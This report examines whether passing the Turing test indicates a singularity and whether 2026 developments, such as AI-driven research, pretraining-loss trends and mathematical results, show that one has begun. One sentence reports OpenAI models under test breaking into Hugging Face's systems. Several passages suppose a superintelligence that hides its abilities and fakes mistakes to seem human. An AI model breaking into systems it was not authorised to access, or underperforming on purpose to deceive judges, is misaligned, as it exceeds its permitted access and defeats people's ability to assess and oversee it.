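Some researchers have replaced the human judge with an AI. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment to test whether language models can pick out the human, and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) compares human judges with GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI judges of speech did badly in *Human or Machine?*, where nine models averaged 45% accuracy and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several called almost everything human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*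 (2026) departs further from Turing's design by putting several AIs and several humans into the same test.

The newest model in Jones and Bergen's work is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later models may well do better, but stronger reasoning and broader knowledge don't necessarily help when judges treat ignorance as a sign of humanity, and developers usually train their chatbots to be open about being AI.

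### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil made his bet in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur. Kapor (2002) predicted in *Bet 1* that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The total stake of $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third, middle member, or their representatives, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text, for two hours each. One trial takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all lie about their lives.

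To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

The pass mark isn't especially strict. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils, its rank would be a matter of luck, and it would meet the second condition at least half the time, since at least two of the four candidates always do. This resembles Jones and Bergen's 50%.

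The bet requires each judge to spend two hours with the computer, whereas an entire game lasts five minutes, or 15 in the longer version. A judge therefore has time to teach the witness something new, come back to it an hour later, and check its life story for contradictions. The rules don't require expert judges, but the committee's main goal must be to prevent cheating, and Kapor or his representative helps choose the judges. The judges are likely to ask harder questions than people ask in small talk.

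One of the 2002 rules requires the judges and foils to be humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. The rule was presumably written with future brain implants in mind, but taken literally today, it might exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work.

According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. Jones and Bergen's result is far stronger than Goostman's, but it doesn't meet the terms of the bet either. The bet's page listed no winner as of April 2026. Kurzweil or the committee can call for a session at any time, and the final one is due in 2029.

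In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet, in response to Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), covers a similarly demanding test that isn't tied to the bet. The estimate that month was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Both forecasts predate the publication of the fifteen-minute experiment.

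## How passing the Turing test relates to reaching the singularity

Danaylov quotes sixteen definitions of the singularity, and none mentions the Turing test. The test could still matter as evidence. If a machine needed every human intellectual skill to pass, a pass would show that human-level AI exists, and Good's intelligence explosion might follow. Whether this reasoning works depends mostly on how long and demanding the test is.

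### The case for a link

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The judge can ask about anything people can discuss in writing.
2. So if the test is long and the judges are skilled, a machine that lacks some ordinary intellectual skill will eventually give itself away.
3. So a machine that passes has roughly the full range of human intellectual skills, which makes it human-level AI.
4. Human-level AI is the starting point of Chalmers's version of Good's argument. If the rest of that argument is right, superintelligence follows.

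According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky also thought highly of the test. They never considered running it, but treated it as a "strong criterion" for what they were trying to build, a machine whose behaviour people would call intelligent in a human.

Kurzweil uses the test as a marker in this way. AI Impacts quotes his 2005 forecast that computers would pass by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". Under the rules of his bet with Kapor, which KurzweilAI published, a computer also counts as having human-level intelligence if judges can't reliably tell it from a human. But in *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he doubts that a test as short as fifteen minutes would be enough.

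In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that an AI able to pass the Turing test will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. He reasons that instantly solving any mathematics problem would give it away as a machine, so to pass, it would have to appear "far less intelligent" than it is.

This makes sense if the test covers every ordinary skill. Machines don't acquire human skills all at once, and they were better than people at arithmetic long before they could hold a conversation. A thorough judge would catch a machine on whatever it did worst, so it would pass only when its weakest skill reached human level. By then its other skills could be well past that level.

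This argument is fairly good for a long test like the one in Kurzweil's bet, but poor for five minutes of small talk.

Even in the long test, a judge can catch the machine only by asking for something the human witnesses can do. Most people who are asked to prove a theorem in topology will reply that they have no idea how, and the machine can reply the same. Expert judges therefore make it a test of expertise only if the human witnesses are experts too, which the rules of the bet don't require. Two hours is also too short to test skills that people exercise over months, such as running a research project.

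### Turing's claim of 1951

Turing expected machines to surpass people, but that claim was separate from the one about his test. Danaylov quotes a 1951 paper in which Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

In his 1950 paper, Turing asked whether a machine could do as well as a person in a guessing game. In 1951, he predicted that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people. Someone who combines the two would conclude that a machine that passes the test can think, and that thinking machines will soon outstrip people. That is close to the popular definition, which therefore has more respectable origins than its critics might suppose.

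Both steps in the argument need support, though. A machine might pass the test without thinking. The test also provides no evidence for the second step, and a thinking machine might stay near the human level for decades if each improvement is harder than the last, as Thorstad argues.

The idea of machines that improve themselves is much older than the Turing test and doesn't depend on machines imitating people. In 1847 a magazine editor named R. Thornton wondered whether mechanical calculators, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects", though those calculators couldn't have passed for human.

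### Passing without surpassing people

A machine passes the Turing test by matching a person, but a singularity requires machines that exceed people and, on most accounts, keep improving. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) defines passing with a formula in which the judge's estimate of the probability that the witness is human must stay at or above a threshold, typically 50%, throughout the conversation. The formula doesn't distinguish a machine slightly more intelligent than a person from one vastly more intelligent. The paper proposes replacing imitation with a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI behaves when it has power over weaker beings.

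Jones and Bergen's results also show that a persona prompt can determine whether a model passes, without making it any more intelligent. A newer experiment weakens one possible interpretation of this result, that the humans who write the prompts deserve much of the credit.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because its training data probably contained far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

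The model passed. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and in the other 3 the judges were too unsure for their verdicts to count. The case for a link between passing the test and reaching the singularity requires a long test. These games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the questioning was not especially searching. The judges were volunteers with no special training, and they asked only about five questions each on average while also having to answer another judge's questions.

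Segersven and Henttonen think such tests measure whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They mention earlier research in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble imitating majority Finns, which doesn't suggest that they were less intelligent. In another experiment, a language model could reproduce the slang and facts of rock climbing but couldn't talk convincingly to climbers about fear. A gap like that could decide a long Turing test, but it has nothing to do with the ability to design better machines.

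A machine can also pass because the judges miss differences between its answers and a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, more than 3,800 people judged pairs of short written answers to questions about stories, one by a person and one by an AI. Those asked to tell the human's answer from GPT-5's did only slightly better than chance. But a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation, typos and length separated the two kinds of answer with about 92% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was a far better judge than the people.

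These figures come from single answers rather than conversations, so they don't apply directly to a Turing test, but a pass could hide similar differences.

### Surpassing people without passing

A machine can also fail the Turing test because it performs too well. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning and games, explains that people sometimes behave unintelligently and that some intelligent behaviour is unlike a human's.

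In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) interprets Turing's test as targeting average human intelligence, so a machine has to make the kinds of mistakes ordinary people make, such as spelling errors, to pass. But companies want models that avoid errors, and Kabbach calls their products "artificial smartness". Kabbach therefore thought that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass.

Jones and Bergen had already reported by then that models had passed the test, so the prediction was too pessimistic. But the way the models passed fits Kabbach's account quite well. In UC San Diego's report on the experiment, Bergen explains that the models won because they made humanlike mistakes, not because of what they knew.

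In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls that early AI researchers tried to keep engineering separate from the simulation of human thought. Engineering meant getting the job done by any method that worked, while in simulation a program that made recognisably human errors would be a triumph. The Turing test rewards success at simulation, but an intelligence explosion would need only the engineering.

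A machine far more intelligent than people could probably fake a few mistakes, as Kurzweil assumes, but it would also have to try. An honest superintelligence would fail the test as soon as the judge asked what it was. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the machine was unable to pass as human or just didn't pretend to be one.

### Whether AI can improve AI

Most adults could pass a Turing test, but hardly any could design a better language model. So a machine that judges could never tell from an ordinary person might still be unable to do AI research.

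The best reply is that a machine that could learn as well as a person wouldn't have to stay ordinary, because its owners could train it in AI research and then run a million copies day and night. This is a serious argument for an intelligence explosion, but it depends on the machine being fast and cheap to copy, and a judge can't determine either from a conversation.

Organisers could make a Turing test more relevant to the singularity by using AI researchers as both the judges and the human witnesses. A machine that passed would have shown that it could discuss AI research like a professional for two hours. That would be impressive, but people who talk well about research aren't always good at doing it, and an experiment may take weeks to produce results, much longer than the test lasts.

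A system could also fail the Turing test and still start the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, if it could write better training algorithms but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

### The four combinations

In the table, "superhuman" means better than people at intellectual work in general.

| | Not superhuman | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | Real: GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, in five-minute games | Hypothetical: a superintelligence that hides its abilities well enough to seem ordinary |
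| **Fails** | Real: ELIZA | Hypothetical: a superintelligence that answers everything perfectly or admits to being an AI |

GPT-4.5 shows that a machine can pass a short Turing test without being superhuman. A superintelligence that fails the test is only a thought experiment, but it seems possible, so passing is probably not necessary for superintelligence.

Deep Blue came close to that last combination in a single field, since it played chess better than the world champion but couldn't hold a conversation. Superhuman intelligence doesn't guarantee an explosion in either row, because any of Chalmers's defeaters could prevent one.

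### What is left of the link

If a machine passed a long Turing test with skilled judges and capable human witnesses who were trying hard to win, that would be good evidence of human-level AI, at least for work that people can do by text. It would support Chalmers's first premise but give very little support to the other two, which take AI from the human level to superintelligence.

Passing the Turing test does not show that the singularity has arrived. Kurzweil expects the singularity to come years after a machine passes. He divides the history of the universe into six "epochs", and passing the test opens the fifth, in which people merge with their technology.

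Even the surviving version may be less useful than it once was, because there is now other evidence about human-level AI. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, they consider three tiers of evidence. The lowest is "Turing-test level", which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two.

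Chen and colleagues' "Turing-test level" is much easier to reach than passing Kurzweil's two-hour interviews, so they haven't shown that a machine would win his bet. But if they are right about the second tier, a win in 2029 would mostly confirm what people already knew. Chen also complains that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and the Turing test doesn't distinguish between them.

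In the comments below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He argues that it matters how a system produces its answers, so the same output can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a computer. This is a problem for anyone who infers that a machine thinks because it passed the Turing test, but it matters much less for the singularity. A machine that could reliably design better machines could start an intelligence explosion whether or not philosophers agreed to call it intelligent.

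Several other measurements bear more directly on the singularity than a Turing test does. To study an intelligence explosion, the most useful are the share of AI research that AI can do unaided and how fast software improves as that share rises. Ideally, researchers would measure software improvement while the stock of chips stayed about the same, since better hardware could otherwise explain the gains. To study a limit on prediction, they could score forecasts recorded in advance and check whether experts can understand AI systems' successes afterwards.

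Kurzweil's account depends most on the price of computing. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a doubling about every sixteen months. His original calculation requires roughly thirty doublings between the early 2030s and the singularity. If spending on computers stayed flat, thirty doublings at that rate would take forty years, which would put the singularity in the early 2070s rather than 2045.

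## Whether the singularity has already begun

In 2026 several well-known technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. Most didn't say which account of the singularity they meant, though the answer depends heavily on it. AI clearly does more AI research than it did a year ago, but it is much less clear that this has started the runaway process Good described.

### What the announcements meant

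Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI models, was early to claim that the singularity had begun. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes his January statement that "we have entered the singularity", and he said much the same in July. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had exceeded their supposed limits, for example by solving open problems in mathematics.

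Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." His version of the singularity is unusually mild. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he argues that the transformation will happen gradually, as people get used to each new capability (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On this view, the singularity can begin while people are still in control and daily life seems normal.

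This makes the claim hard to test, because if every new capability is a sign of the singularity, ordinary progress confirms it. Franco Scapin, co-founder of the technology firm Rocbird, makes a similar complaint in Revista Mercado's *Un especialista cuestionó la idea de que la IA ya esté en la “singularidad”* (2026). He adds that Altman was answering a question in an hour-long interview, not presenting a technical result. Altman may not have meant that AI has overtaken people. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), reports that a year earlier he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030.

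In an August letter, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was a boom in new businesses. Stripe told Kahn that from January, incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50% on the year before. The median new customer was also earning 50% more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage.

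Those are big changes, but Stripe's customers may not be typical. Kahn also cites an analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI has probably made it easier to run a company alone, but that isn't the threshold in any of the three accounts of the singularity.

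Jack Clark of Anthropic made the most detailed case that the singularity is under way, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says that 2026 brought "convincing evidence" that it has begun. His examples include solutions to famous mathematics problems, trials of drugs that were largely designed by AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

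But Clark's main claim is a forecast. He tells his audience to expect faster progress across all of science "in the coming years", and presents the 2026 results as the first signs of it. The sentence he quotes from Vinge also applies only when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark argues that AI may now be capable of frontier science, which is a considerably weaker claim. He gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028, so he evidently thinks the singularity can begin before such an AI exists.

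Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious about the date. In May he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". But he also predicted changes a hundred times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to IT之家.

### Who stands to gain

All of these speakers have money at stake. When Altman spoke, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later that year. Musk, Clark and Hassabis have AI companies to promote, and Stripe earns fees from the new businesses it described. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

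Their interests are a good reason to look for evidence other than their word, but not a reason to think the claim is false. People with such interests don't all hold the same opinion, either. Jensen Huang would profit from the excitement as much as anyone, because he is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. But IT之家 reports that he played down talk of a singularity as largely speculation. Clark tells readers that he helps to cause the events he describes and wants to be clear about his "own culpability".

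### What the doubters say

Several of the July statements came after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Critics blamed the break-in on poor security.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and that this hadn't happened. He may well be right about present systems, but none of the three accounts requires AI to do either. Good hoped the machine would be docile, and an obedient machine could design a better machine as well as an independent one could. Jackson is more concerned with whether people stay in control of AI than with whether the word "singularity" applies.

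Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, raise two objections in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). The first is that today's models can't make themselves smarter. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, however much people use it, and a smarter model needs another training run, which people start.

This is true, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better successor, and a model with fixed settings could do that without rewriting itself while running. The stronger part of the objection is that people still start every round of improvement. Researchers can measure how much people contribute to each round, and OpenAI has begun to publish figures on this.

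Riemer and Peter's second objection is that "surpass" assumes a single scale of intelligence, when AI is far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do. This is a problem for the popular definition, but less so for the idea of an intelligence explosion, since Chalmers's version needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself.

Crowcroft argues that people have used tools to make better tools since the days of flint, and that programmers have used compilers and debuggers to build better software for decades. But those tools left nearly all the thinking to people, so the comparison holds only as long as AI does the same. Crowcroft partly concedes this, saying that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from AI coding and optimising itself is "certainly a thing slowly arriving".

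Other critics apply a stricter standard. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Live Science that the singularity usually means a step beyond AGI, and he thinks AI hasn't reached AGI yet. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten tasks that AGI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly says that the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything".

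These are reasonable tests of superintelligence, but they are too strict for the start of an intelligence explosion, which could happen without AI writing a good screenplay. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in Built In's *What Is Technological Singularity?*, suggests that people may also reach superintelligence without a singularity, "by human sweat and ingenuity".

Seth also warns that the future looks steep and the past looks flat from anywhere on an exponential curve, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. Kurzweil's "knee" has the same problem. This illusion wouldn't explain a measured change in the growth rate, however, and some researchers think they have found one.

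Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports that two South African experts accepted the same test for the singularity but disagreed about whether it had begun.

### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI has published two reports on how much its researchers rely on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

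By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In May, agents still ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. These figures don't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research, because they count running time, and an agent can spend eight hours on something useless.

The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November and has better evidence, because it estimates how often agents finish the job without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

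| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is rapid improvement for seven months, though it is very uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

This is far from an explosion. Suppose AI could do 46% of all AI research instantly and at no cost, but gave no help with the rest. People would still have to do the other 54%, so research would be at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. As in Thorstad's example, a tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90% of the work. Agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, which makes 1.9 too low, but researchers presumably give agents the tasks that suit them best, which makes it too high.

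The work left to people also includes the most important decisions. In September, OpenAI reported that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November, the company said that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

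Estimates of the overall effect on researchers' productivity are rough. In a July note, METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of around four times at Anthropic and around two times in its own work on the question, and warns that both sources recommend great caution. The reported increases in code are larger. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as many lines as before, and by October Clark put the company's output at almost ten times its earlier level. But more code isn't the same as more research, and in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents make individual researchers a little more than twice as productive.

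A doubling would be a remarkable gain from a technology this new, but Good's argument also needs that gain to feed back into still faster research. In the spring, Todd thought researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up AI progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

### Whether AI progress is speeding up

The most striking evidence since then comes from pretraining loss. Language models first learn by predicting text, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published its record of this loss in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. This makes the figures harder to dismiss as advertising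 than a remark on a podcast.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

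An intelligence explosion might well look like this in its first year. So might several other things.

The LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks the change mostly reflects a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. In early 2026 it released a model, code-named Spud, that combined two years of ordinary human research, then ran larger training runs on computing power it had already accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

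Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only about 0.044, well under half the reduction from nine months at the new rate. So the backlog of research can't explain the whole change unless the old rate was unusually low. It may have been, if scaling had stalled, and the larger training runs would account for some of the rest. If gw is right, the improvement should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI-driven research is the cause, the improvement should continue or get faster. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

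Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful, so a model can improve a great deal with little change in loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

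Loss can apparently also improve suddenly without a matching jump in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when two broad indexes of capability didn't. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model might be much better at predicting the next word but only somewhat better at working through a long problem.

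The capability indexes do show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of the four measures it examines, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at the companies separately and found that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nobody said that about OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training, and that Anthropic got it later.

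Good's account of an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep speeding up. A company that doubles its rate of progress once and then stays at that rate does not meet this condition.

Evidence from outside the AI companies is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of public discoveries around January 2026. According to the findings quoted in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, discovery accelerated sharply for security flaws and somewhat in mathematics, but did not change dramatically in optimisation. Optimisation, which includes making algorithms more efficient, is the closest of the three to improving AI. METR notes that companies may be keeping discoveries private. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) found little sign that academic papers contained more results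 than before.

Both studies came before the autumn, when the mathematics changed considerably. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, down from a previous record of about 2.37. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, and neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Bauschard argues that AI is now producing knowledge that helps build better AI, and that this loop is what "singularity" has always meant.

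The loop exists, but it can weaken and stop. Algorithms with record-breaking exponents have usually been too unwieldy to use on matrices of practical size, so this proof may not make any AI system faster.

The companies still describe full recursive self-improvement as something in the future. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which suggests he doesn't think it is happening yet. What Altman and Clark say is consistent with their companies' statements only if "begun" means something much smaller than an intelligence explosion.

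Outsiders may find it hard to tell when that changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Whether AI has surpassed people

The case that the singularity has begun is strong in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released 722 papers that address more than 370 open problems. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Three months earlier, Claude had produced only a partial result on a related question. Bauschard cites Yudkowsky's observation that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so it would be unfair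 to decide now that it never mattered.

In July, Yaniv Romano, an engineering professor at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that Altman might be right if "singularity" means AI is better than people at solving problems. The autumn results support Romano's view for mathematical problems.

They provide much less evidence about other work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 lists a score of 41.3% for the model, roughly double the scores it lists for the next-best models. So the best AI system available still does worse than the professional on almost three in five projects.

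Human performance on this test is presumably below 100%, since a second human professional wouldn't match the first on every project either. The best agent scored only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so the score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

Sceptics' examples of AI failures have been going out of date at a similar speed. Live Science reports that the best model scored 30.2% in July on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests how well AI learns new skills, while people generally scored close to 100%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anyone who cites a particular failure as evidence that AI hasn't surpassed people should check that the latest models still fail in that way.

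AI now solves well-defined mathematical problems better than nearly everyone, but it hasn't surpassed professionals at freelance work in general. Mathematics may be a poor guide to other work because a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is rarely possible for a design or a video.

### Merger and the billionfold threshold

Kurzweil's account is the easiest to test, because he described it in such detail. The merger of people with machines that he predicted hasn't happened. No nanobots connect anyone's neurons to outside computers, and nobody does most of their thinking on artificial hardware. Kahn notes that Musk and Altman have talked about an eventual need for people to merge with computers, so even they treat it as a future event.

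People who consult a chatbot all day could claim to have merged with AI in a loose sense. That is closer to Vinge's intelligence amplification than to the direct brain connection Kurzweil described.

Machine intelligence is also nowhere near the required amount. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert-level researchers. If all the chips in the world could run a hundred times as many, which is a generous assumption, the total would be 2 billion, or about a quarter of the number of people alive. Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is a billion times all human intelligence, so the total would still have to grow about four-billion-fold, which takes 32 doublings.

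None of this counts against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. Rapid progress in 2026 fits his prediction of human-level AI by 2029, but by his definition the singularity has not happened yet.

### Whether forecasts have failed

Vinge expected people's models of the world to stop working at the singularity. Live Science cites his warning that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and notes that 2026 has been full of unexpected events. But surprise alone is weak evidence that the singularity has begun, because technology has surprised people in every decade.

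Some forecasts have held up fairly well. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it reported success on schedule. This is an imperfect test, since the company was working to make the forecast come true and also judged the result. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a singularity beyond which nobody can predict events.

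The fall in pretraining loss is a better candidate for a failure of prediction, because it went against expectations based on scaling laws. But within days people proposed ordinary explanations, such as a backlog of human research, and Vinge's limit requires surprises that experts can't explain even in hindsight.

The new mathematics comes closest to being beyond human understanding. Kahn reports that people may need months or even years to work through OpenAI's October papers, but a slow read isn't an impossible one, and at least some of the work can clearly be understood. According to Bauschard, independent mathematicians have already written up the matrix multiplication argument and extended it, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

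Romano's worry is more serious in the long run. He points out that checking AI's results can take longer than the years of human work they replace, and that students who rely on AI may never learn to check them. Computers can verify some proofs, which reduces the work of checking, but a proof can be verified without anybody understanding it. If Romano is right, people could lose track of how progress happens because they have become worse at following it, even if a well-trained person could still understand all of AI's reasoning.

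### Which accounts the evidence meets

| Account | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Partly met | AI does a substantial and growing share of AI research, but nobody has shown that each improvement brings the next one sooner |
| AI surpasses people generally | Partly met | AI is ahead in mathematics and behind on most freelance projects |
| Limit on prediction | Not met | Some forecasts still succeed, and experts can explain the surprises afterwards |
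| Kurzweil's accelerating growth | Not met | There has been no merger, and machine intelligence is billions of times below his threshold |

Hassabis's "foothills" describes this evidence better than Altman's "in the singularity." The conclusion about the intelligence explosion is the most likely to change soon, and OpenAI's loss figures over the next year could change it in either direction.

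## What surveys show about public knowledge of AI and the singularity

In April 2023, about two in five American adults told pollsters they had heard at least something about the "AI singularity". Most other survey evidence is about AI in general, including what people think it can do and when they expect it to overtake humans. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States.

### Who has heard of the singularity

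The two-in-five figure comes from Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), an online survey of 2,203 adults conducted from 3 to 6 April. Respondents said how much they had seen, read or heard about AGI, and then about AI singularity, which the pollsters explained as "the point at which artificial general intelligence exceeds human intelligence".

| How much they had heard | AGI | AI singularity |
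|---|---|---|
| A lot | 18% | 12% |
| Some | 41% | 29% |
| Not much | 22% | 27% |
| Nothing at all | 18% | 32% |

Morning Consult's own summary, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, counts people as aware of the singularity if they have heard "a lot" or "some" about it. People who have heard "not much" have presumably heard of it too, and including them would bring the figure to 68%.

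Both numbers probably overstate how many people knew the word in 2023, because the question explained it. Someone who had read an article about machines overtaking people could honestly answer "some" without having seen the term. Some of the 12% who said they had heard "a lot" may also have been exaggerating. Pollsters can estimate how common this is by asking about a made-up term, but Morning Consult didn't.

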